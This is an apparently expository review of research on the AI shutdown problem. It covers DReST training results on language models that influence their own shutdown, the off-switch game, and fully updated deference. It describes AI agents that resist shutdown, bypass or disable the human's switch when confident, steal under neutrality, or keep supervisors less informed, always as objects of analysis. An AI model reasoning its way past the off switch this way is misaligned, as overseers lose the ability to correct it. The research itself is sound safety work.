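The neural networks trained with DReST were also more useful on the new grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorizing the training grids.

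An agent that chooses one length about 79 per cent of the time on every grid gets a Neutrality score of 0.75. An agent that splits evenly on three quarters of the grids and always chooses the same length on the rest averages the same score. The two cases are very different in the proof, because an agent that always chooses the same length has a preference.

The choices offered to the language model come close to a sweetening test. The coin in the long run was always worth more, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. The default model took the long run in all 1,000 test prompts, while the DReST model took the long run in 436 and the short run in 564. An agent that was merely indifferent at one ratio of coin values would have switched to the better coin at others. But the coins were worth at most 55, so the result is little evidence of a lack of preference that survives improvements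 of any size.

For the theory to work, training on these choices with certain outcomes must make the agent neutral when outcomes are uncertain. In 100 prompts, Cullen and colleagues gave the small Llama model a chance to influence a human overseer and so make an early shutdown less likely. The default model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent.

The later version reports a larger test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts and then tested them on 500 in which influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. A neutral agent should always decline to influence it.

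| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score on certain choices | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The last two rows apply to different ways of running the model. If Qwen always takes its most likely option, it influences shutdown in fewer than 1 prompt in 100. If it samples from its probabilities, as language models commonly do, it influences shutdown about 30 per cent of the time. Scores on the training task were nearly perfect, but neutrality was far from complete on the choices that matter for shutdown.

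In three control tests of what the models had learned, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so was better at every length, was close to even when it made no difference at any length, and leaned mildly against it when it was worse. Neutrality predicts roughly this pattern. Llama stayed reluctant even when influencing shutdown was better at every length, so it seems to have learned partly to leave shutdown alone. That may be safer in these prompts, but Thornley thought nobody could be confident how far this kind of trained aversion would extend.

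### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad criticizes both the theorems that motivate POST and the agents that result from it. The objection to the theorems is that they describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog unconditionally prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad adds to Thornley's model a first move in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, before the agent decides whether to tamper with the button.

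A shutdown request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may end badly. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to tampering with the button after a request, even if it doesn't object to tampering in general. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation then fails, and the First Theorem no longer applies.

Both effects depend on the agent's goals. When an agent that cares only about paperclips receives the request, it learns that someone is about to press the button, which gives it more reason to act quickly. News of a coming disaster will influence it only if the disaster would reduce the number of paperclips. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown problem could assume an agent with so little concern for people, but wants them to argue for the assumption.

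POST is meant for the case in which that assumption is true. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a backstop in case the agent learns the wrong goals. They expect it to be easier to train reliably than good goals, because trajectory length is easy to observe and the rule is simple. They acknowledge that it might be just as hard, and plan to test how well it carries over to new situations compared with other conditions. If Thorstad is right about most agents, the backstop will seldom matter.

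The objection to POST agents themselves is that they perform badly. Thorstad compares them to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent similarly does its best for each length of life and ignores its power to change that length.

In Thorstad's grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A DReST agent chooses at random between the two lengths and still gets a full Usefulness score. If the short run yields one coin and the long run yields two, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run yields 100 coins, it averages 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad points out that designers of such a grid can make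 the loss as large as they like, though with two lengths and an even split it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

Cullen and colleagues agree that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense. Their main answer is that the random choice belongs to training, and that in deployment, where every length is possible, a neutral agent can plan for the long term. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off in between. Taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It can also be careful about accidents. Its designers can define shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a broken robot that never gets the signal hasn't had a shorter life in the relevant sense. The agent will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic before it crosses the road.

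A neutral agent won't spend resources to keep itself running, which is what collecting the extra coins in Thorstad's grid requires. People who want it to run longer can leave the shutdown button unpressed. This reply works when the agent's lifetime is up to them, but it is weaker when the agent's own conduct determines whether they press. Suppose that honest work earns the user $1 now, theft earns $2, and an agent that is still running at the next step earns another $100. The chance of an early shutdown is 1 per cent after honest work and 99 per cent after theft. Honest work has an expected value of about $100 and theft about $3. But theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals.

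An agent that satisfies POST can make the tax dodger's mistake, and POST can't prevent this without letting the agent care about when shutdown comes. POST's defenders propose switching the agent off, which it won't resist, and retraining it to place no value on the proceeds of theft, so that honest work is better at both trajectory lengths. This corrects reckless behaviour case by case, after it has happened. That is acceptable if the first theft is small, but much less so if a single reckless act can do lasting damage before anybody presses the button.

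## The off-switch game and how much human error deference can bear

An indifferent agent allows shutdown because compensation covers its loss, and a neutral agent because it won't pay for a longer life. In the off-switch game, the agent has a different reason: the person at the switch may know something that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set up the game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind, worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot can only estimate it. The robot moves first and has three options:

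1. Act at once without giving the human a say, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
2. Wait. The robot proposes the action, and the human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of its other two options.

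In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which a robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, she approves 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8.

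The expected value of acting is G − L, where G is the average gain, counting harmful cases as 0, and L is the average harm, counting good cases as 0. For the hotel, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth G, because the human stops every harmful case.

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers a human who lets the robot act exactly when U is zero or more. In that case Δ is the smaller of G and L, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, even if the robot is very confident. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, he is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants it, but asking is still worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking without asking.

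Designers don't have to set a compensation here, but the theorem depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the human approved 70 per cent of proposals whatever their merits, waiting would be worth 0.7 × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting (E[U]) and switching off (0). At best, waiting would tie with the better of the two, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to the result that Soares and colleagues got with utility indifference.

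### An agent that is certain

Suppose the robot is sure the action is worth exactly 10. If the human never errs, waiting and acting are both worth 10. If the human wrongly refuses one proposal in a thousand, waiting is worth 9.99, so the robot acts without asking. If the robot is sure the action is worth −10, and the human wrongly approves one proposal in a thousand, waiting is worth −0.01, so the robot switches itself off.

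By Corollary 1, when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. Any chance of human error therefore makes waiting worse than that alternative for a certain robot.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved a similar result for a robot that learns what the human values from the human's past choices. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons between options, estimated the human's utility, and then decided whether to act, wait or do nothing. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never waited. Robots that kept a range of possible utilities sometimes waited, and it made little difference which of three methods they used to estimate that range. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on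 models, such as ordinary neural networks, that give no measure of their uncertainty.

### Uncertainty against mistaken corrections

Theorem 2 applies when the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

A correction occurs when the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. Responsiveness is how fast the human's probability of approving rises as U rises, averaged over the robot's belief about U. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. If responsiveness is zero or negative, no amount of uncertainty gives the robot a positive reason to wait.

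If μ = 1 and σ = 1, the robot expects the action to be worth 1 and believes there is a 16 per cent chance that it is harmful.

| Share of decisions the human gets wrong | Responsiveness | Probability of correction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 5 per cent | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| 10 per cent | 0.194 | 0.227 | −0.033 |

Human errors reduce Δ by making the human's decisions less sensitive to U and by making the human overrule the robot more often.

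### A human who is right with probability p

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. A human who decides correctly with the same probability p in both cases is called p-rational.

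A p-rational human approves good actions with probability p and harmful ones with probability 1 − p, so

wait = p × G − (1 − p) × L

act = G − L

This follows the proof of their main theorem. The statement of the theorem has a slip in the second term, p where the proof has 1 − p, and under it a perfect human would approve every harmful action. Subtracting gives

wait − act = p × L − (1 − p) × G

Comparing waiting with switching off in the same way gives wait − off = p × G − (1 − p) × L. The robot therefore waits as long as the human's error rate, 1 − p, is no more than the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L.

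In the simplest case, the action is worth either +1 or −1, the robot gives probability q to its being good, and the human judges correctly with probability p. If q is above one half, acting is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth p + q − 1, so the robot waits only if p is at least q. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the action is good therefore defers only to a human who is right at least 90 per cent of the time. If q is below one half, the alternative to waiting is switching off, which is worth 0, so the robot waits only if p is at least 1 − q. In both cases p must be at least one half, so the robot never gains by deferring to a human who decides by tossing a coin.

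For the first hotel, the tolerable error rate is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For the second, where Rob is 90 per cent sure, it is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. Neth, who calculated the second figure, adds that for any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough in its belief will bypass the human.

Deference can survive far more missed errors than mistaken refusals. In the second hotel example, Rob gains by asking even if Alice catches only one bad booking in a hundred, provided she never refuses one that she would like. Even if she catches every bad booking, Rob stops asking once she accidentally refuses good ones more than 1.2 per cent of the time. When an agent is confident that it should act, nearly all of the danger to deference comes from mistaken presses of the switch. Making the switch hard to press by accident would therefore do more to preserve the incentive to defer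 than training people to spot more of the agent's errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. Neth shows that the comparison fails once the human can err, because deferring means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If she refuses, Rob thinks there is still about a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel. The booking would be worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is still about 2.8. Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel even if she refused.

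### How fast the margin vanishes

In the +1 or −1 case, the robot can defer without losing value as long as the human errs no more often than the robot thinks it might be wrong. With a bell curve, it can tolerate less human error. The table gives results for a robot that expects the action to be worth 1 and faces a p-rational human.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ with a perfect human | Human error the robot tolerates |
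|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | about 2 in a million |

Deference in the off-switch game therefore has some margin for error, unlike exact indifference, and that margin shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain. At a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary careful supervisor would probably be reliable enough for the robot to defer to, but at 0.25 nobody would be. The robot would still care what the human wants, but it would conclude that a refusal is much more likely to be a mistake than a correction.

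The tolerated error falls faster than the probability of harm because, under a bell curve with a positive mean, harmful actions are usually only slightly harmful, so the human's veto prevents little loss. The robot tolerates more error when its belief includes a small chance of disaster. Suppose it thinks an action is worth 1 with 99 per cent probability and −50 otherwise. Then G is 0.99 and L is 0.5, and the robot tolerates a human error rate of up to about 34 per cent. If the bad outcome were only −1, it would tolerate 1 per cent. So an agent can be nearly certain that it is right and still defer to a fairly unreliable person, provided it gives enough probability to being badly wrong.

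Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the human approves is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfect, and as β grows the human's choice approaches a coin toss. They plotted the boundary between waiting and not waiting, but it also has a simple formula. With a Gaussian belief, Δ is zero at exactly

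β = σ² / (2|μ|)

At that value, for every size u, the robot thinks the action is as likely to be worth +u and be stopped by the human as to be worth −u and be stopped, so the gains and losses from the switch cancel. With μ = 1, the tolerable β is 0.5 at a standard deviation of 1, 0.125 at 0.5, and about 0.031 at 0.25. At the first of these limits, the human may be wrong at least one time in ten about any action worth between −1.1 and 1.1. At the second and third, this is true only of actions worth less than 0.27 and 0.07 either way. Here too the allowance shrinks to zero as the robot becomes sure, though it does so in proportion to σ².

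With several agents, a more rational human supervisor does not always make an agent more willing to defer. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human which of two moves to make. Averaging over all pairs of a family of simple games, they found a nearly straight boundary between asking and not asking. The surer the defender is about which game it is playing, the more rational the human has to be for it to ask. They also studied two agents that are unsure whether they are in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on what the other does. In some of those cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

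### Costs, other sources and private knowledge

In the original game, the robot loses nothing by asking the human. If asking lowers the payoff by h, through delay or use of the human's attention, waiting is worthwhile only if Δ is at least h. With h = 0.01, the robot in the table above with a standard deviation of 1 would still ask a perfect human, but the robot with 0.5 would not. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers when sending messages lowers the payoff, even to a perfectly rational human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback among three assumptions that need to change only slightly for deference to fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, without analysing it, that designers could penalise the robot for disabling its switch. This would widen the margin, just as a penalty for interfering does for a fixed reward.

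The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there are others, the robot may do better to disable the switch, consult another source and then decide. This can happen even when the human's error rate is well within the allowance. A robot whose belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 will wait for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, because waiting is worth 1.025 and acting at once is worth 1. But bypassing the human and learning the true value of U from another source would be worth 1.083. For the robot to defer, the human would have to be at least as reliable as its best alternative source, and a capable agent may have good ones.

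Even a human who reasons perfectly may not be worth waiting for. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a human who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

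| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. If it waited with the older code too, the human would decide wrongly every time, refusing that code where it works and allowing it where it fails. The human would have made no mistake in reasoning, but from the assistant's position p would be zero.

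Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private knowledge can always defer without loss, and that an assistant that knows everything the human knows need never defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited message can make the assistant defer less often. The more an AI system knows that its supervisors don't, the less a low human error rate can be relied on to keep it deferring.

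### Misjudging the human

A robot that overestimates how often the human errs may stop deferring. It bypasses the switch only if it expects the action to be good. If it expects harm, it switches itself off without asking, which is safe but denies the human the chance to approve a useful action. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot does better to wait, but a robot that thinks the rate is 10 per cent acts at once and loses 0.025 in expected value.

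A robot that overestimates the human's reliability stops for accidental presses of the off switch and carries out harmful proposals that the human approved by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. A robot that thinks the human errs 5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10, waits and loses 0.033.

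The two mistakes are about equally serious by the robot's own calculation, but they differ a great deal for the people involved, who can still switch off a robot that waits too readily but not one that bypasses them. The calculation also depends on the robot's belief about U being sound. If the robot is overconfident about U, the 0.025 can greatly underestimate what people lose when it acts alone.

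### Uncertainty and usefulness

One remedy is to make the agent less certain how much people would value its action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a model where a designer builds robots for customers with different preferences. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of this value. If the designer makes the robot treat these indications as noisier than they are, the robot has a stronger incentive to wait but makes less use of what customers have told it. Its average value to them is highest when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Beyond that point, a stronger incentive to wait goes with a lower average value.

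The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The human in this game can only allow or stop what the robot proposes, and a robot that knows little about the human's preferences will often propose the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

Suppose the evidence supports a standard deviation of 0.5, the action has an expected value of 1, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. A robot using that standard deviation waits for the human only if the error rate is below 0.42 per cent, so it acts alone. If the designers inflate its standard deviation to 1, the threshold rises to 7.1 per cent and the robot waits. Under the accurate standard deviation, waiting is worth about 0.954, so keeping the switch in use loses a little under 5 per cent of the action's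 value. Nearly all of that loss comes from the human stopping good actions by accident.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined the same exchange for a robot that receives an order at every step. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and then does whatever seems best. With an accurate model of the human, the second robot does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the human's orders are always optimal. Its advantage comes entirely from the times when it disobeys. The less rational the human, the larger this advantage is in the long run, but the robot takes longer to reach it because it learns less from each order.

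A robot with accurate beliefs will therefore never choose to give up the 5 per cent, because it estimates that a human who errs that often isn't worth obeying. Designers who want it to wait anyway must think its estimates may be wrong in ways it hasn't allowed for. They are then relying on the robot's uncertainty to protect them from errors in its beliefs, even though those same beliefs determine how uncertain it is.

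## When the agent's model of the human or of value is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game decides once, using the beliefs it starts with. An assistant that works for someone for months sees many of that person's decisions, and each should make it more certain of what they want. Since the robot defers only because it is uncertain, learning can gradually eliminate its deference, even when what it learns is correct.

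### Two approvals are enough

Suppose an action is worth +1 or −1, the human judges it correctly with probability p, and the robot starts with even odds. The robot defers only while its confidence that the action is good is no higher than p. If the human has approved the same action once before, that confidence is exactly p, so waiting and acting are both worth 2p − 1. After a second approval the confidence is

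p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is higher than p for every p between one half and one, so the robot does better to bypass the human. A more reliable human doesn't postpone this point, because each approval is then stronger evidence. The table uses p = 0.9.

| Earlier approvals | Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
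| 3 | 99.86% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.002% |

This reasoning is sound if the human's mistakes are independent, like separate coin tosses. If the human refused after approving twice, the robot's confidence would only fall back to 90 per cent. It would still act, so it gains nothing by asking again.

But someone who misunderstands an action this week will probably misunderstand it next week. If the human simply repeats a first judgement, five approvals are no better evidence than one, and the robot should stay 90 per cent sure. Suppose also that before the next proposal the human has an even chance of noticing any mistake, and never turns against a good action. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth 0.85, and acting without it 0.8. But after two approvals, a robot that treats them as independent values waiting at 0.888 and acting at 0.976, so it bypasses the human, who might have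 caught a mistake.

Overrating the human's judgement has a similar effect. Suppose the robot starts out only 20 per cent sure that the action is good, and the human is right 60 per cent of the time. Two approvals should raise its confidence to 36 per cent, and it should switch itself off. If it believes that the human is right 90 per cent of the time, the same two approvals make it 95 per cent sure, and it acts without consulting the human again. It expects to gain about 0.91, but the true expected value is −0.28.

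Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that received an order at every step and chose among ten actions. As it learned the human's preferences it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. A wrong estimate of the human's rationality did not affect one kind of learner, which picks whichever preferences make the past orders most likely. The wrong estimate scales all those preferences by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But that learner keeps a single best guess, and in simulations by Benavoli and colleagues a robot with a single best guess never waited for the human. The results are compatible because Milli's robot receives orders whether or not it asks for them.

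### Fully updated deference

An Arbital article, *Problem of fully updated deference*, turns this into a general objection to basing corrigibility on uncertainty about values. If people's behaviour reveals what the AI should value, the AI can do better by learning what they know and then acting on it without them than by deferring to them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and it concludes that blue was wrong. If the other two theories are equally likely, and acting on the right one is worth 1 and on the wrong one 0, guessing is worth 0.5. Shutting down is worth h, the share of the possible value that people would achieve by themselves, so the AI accepts shutdown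 if h is above 0.5. With a thousand equally likely theories left, the threshold falls to 0.001, so the AI would accept shutdown even if people would achieve very little by themselves.

But the AI can also resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If finding out uses up 1 per cent of the value, this option keeps 99 per cent of it however many theories there are, and the AI accepts shutdown only if people could achieve at least 99 per cent of what it could. Even an AI that hasn't learned anything yet has a reason to resist if it expects to be able to learn later.

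*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the same incentive in an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. The robot proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut down. If a second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a round, then proposing it, and repeating it for the remaining 99 rounds if the human approves, has an expected value of 49.5. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot stays on. The post's remedy is to let the human also answer "wait", meaning that the robot should drop this action but may propose others. The robot can then infer from an instruction to shut down that nothing else is worth proposing. The remedy depends on the human choosing the right answer, and the post argues that people will make more mistakes as plans get longer.

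The Arbital article argues that making the AI believe it can't learn any more by watching people would also remove its reason to defer. A button press is informative only if people's actions depend on what is truly valuable, and in that case the AI can learn from those actions. If no evidence could settle the AI's doubts about what is valuable, it averages over the possibilities and pursues the average as if it were a fixed goal. The article ends up seeking an AI that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after accounting for people's objections, but offers no design for one.

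Stuart Russell, who proposed building AI that is uncertain about human preferences, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, debated in the Astral Codex Ten article whether such an AI would stay open to correction. Russell argues that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so the AI will propose it and let people refuse unless it is certain that watching is harmless. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will foresee the point when it no longer expects useful evidence and stops exploring, and will protect itself until then.

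Russell also thinks the paperclip example relies on a prior that rules out almost everything people could want. He says that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that would give people 99.9 per cent of the value, people would still do far better than they could on their own. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

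Russell's 99.9 per cent refers to how well people fare, and if they fare that well, a shutdown button may be unnecessary. The button matters if the AI settles on something much worse, which is also when a fully updated AI has a reason to resist shutdown. Russell's reply therefore defends the outcome but does not make shutdown more reliable. He also measures error by its effect on people, and a small specification error can have a very large effect.

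### One wrong sign

Carey designed the game with the sign error, discussed above under compensation, to show this. A hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case in ten, the agent's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the agent values the risky path at 54 when θ is 1.

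If every agent had the right formula, the human could tell the agent which path to take, and the game would be worth about 1.5. A faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human says. As in the games with a detour, the human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.45, so the human expects to lose at least 1.05.

In the next version, the human can tell the agent to shut down after it has entered the risky path, and shutting down is worth 0. This doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on. The agent also can't learn from the human's objections. Under its formula, neither the safe path nor shutdown is ever best, and it assumes that people's rare mistakes are random, so it treats both orders as mistakes that reveal nothing about θ. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but certain about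 the sign.

The third version hard-codes shutdown and is worth 0.9 on average. The human can order every agent to take the safe path and order shutdown if one takes the risky path anyway, so the 90 per cent of agents with the right formula earn 1 and the rest earn 0.

The off-switch theorems don't cover Carey's faulty agent because they assume an agent's beliefs about the human's values are correct given the evidence. Carey adds that a badly chosen discount rate (how much less the agent values later rewards) could cause the same failure. To rely on the theorems, designers would need an agent uncertain about everything that might matter, with no serious bugs in its approximations. Carey thinks that is too much to require of a safeguard meant to work when everything else has gone wrong.

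### Whether the agent wants an answer

Neth gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer, even without a programming mistake. The first is that the agent may not value learning. I. J. Good's standard result about the value of free information covers only agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses a range of probabilities when evidence is scarce. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to learn something because it might mislead them.

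A real agent also cannot be certain of updating correctly. Exact updating is intractable in general, so the agent must approximate, and a sufficiently advanced agent will know this. Suppose Rob, the robot that is 90 per cent sure Alice wants the expensive hotel, expects to misinterpret 2 per cent of her answers. Even if Alice never makes a mistake, asking her is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40, so he books without asking.

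Neth's second reason is that the agent may not be certain of learning what people really prefer. A better microphone might fix a noisy channel, but people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. Designers could try to build an agent that ignores this possibility, but it would understand people poorly and be less useful.

One objection is that an agent shouldn't defer to someone whose answers are unreliable. Neth agrees that this seems right if the agent's prior is reasonable, but designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write down people's values correctly. Writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

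The two hotel examples show how much Rob's choice depends on his prior. Suppose the booking's value to Alice is in fact uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, but Rob's prior is uniform between −10 and 90, and Alice answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Rob expects to gain 0.32 by booking without asking. Asking is actually worth 17.48 on average and booking without asking is worth 10, so Alice loses 7.48 on average. With the correct prior, Rob would have deferred even if Alice had been wrong 30 per cent of the time.

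Neth argues that it is hard to prove AI will be beneficial, because strong guarantees require strong assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, and very little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover most agents.

### What counts as a human mistake

To estimate how reliable a person is, the agent needs a model of how people make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues use random noise in their simulations, but they also consider a human who can't distinguish options whose values differ by less than a threshold. A robot that is certain of the values then has a reason not to defer only when the options are that close. When the difference is larger, the human always chooses correctly, so deferring is as good as the best alternative. Two people with the same overall error rate can therefore give such a robot different incentives to defer.

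The analysis assumes that the human and the robot share a correct prior. Benavoli and colleagues doubt this would hold in practice and suggest looking for priors that favour deferring to people.

An agent may also see mistakes in people's choices where there are none. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the people usually have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently the next time.

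Suppose a person chooses perfectly whenever they have a preference, but picks at random in the 20 per cent of pairs where they can't compare the options. If they see every pair twice, they reverse their choice in 10 per cent of pairs. An agent that blames every reversal on error, and thinks errors are equally likely on every pair, infers an error rate of about 5.3 per cent. Rob, in the example where he is 90 per cent sure, would bypass anyone with an error rate above 1.2 per cent, so he would bypass this person even though they have never chosen the worse option. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options would avoid this mistake.

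Reliability also depends on what the human and the agent each know. In a second version of the file-deletion game from Garber and colleagues, telling the human more can make the assistant ask less often. The assistant has code of type A or B, and the computer runs one of three versions of its operating system, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Computer runs | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
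| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting. The human allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and waiting only when it has code B, which raises the average to 4/3. The human then allows code on 1.1 and refuses it on 1.0, which is right for code B and wrong for code A. If the assistant still always waited, the average would be 7/6.

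Changing what the assistant and the human can tell each other can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, so a partial report may be worse for deference than either silence or a full report. Reducing what the human can tell the assistant may also make it defer less.

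The lost deference may matter even though more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff may leave out things that people care about. They also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask. Giving that human more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep them less informed.

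### Wider priors, several human models and a small module

Russell's remedy is to give the agent a prior broad enough to include the truth. Simulations by Milli and colleagues gave this some support. When the robot's model left out features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than one with the correct model and eventually learned to act as well as possible.

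Broad priors may also be computationally feasible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helps people in the video game Minecraft while considering more than 10^400 possible goals. Even a prior that broad gives no probability to goals that its designers' description can't express. Carey's faulty agent had both values of θ in its prior, and adding more values wouldn't have corrected the sign. A broad prior also doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference, because the agent expects to narrow its beliefs later.

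Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how to write uncertainty about values into a system that learns by gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly.

The robot could also test whether its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues let a robot obey its first ten orders while it checks whether its model could explain each order on its own. If the model often couldn't, the robot goes on obeying indefinitely. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. Carey describes an error that the test would miss. Suppose an agent records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it acts alone. Its predictions of the human's orders look perfect,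 so it passes the test and then repeats the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the agent ignores shutdown from then on.

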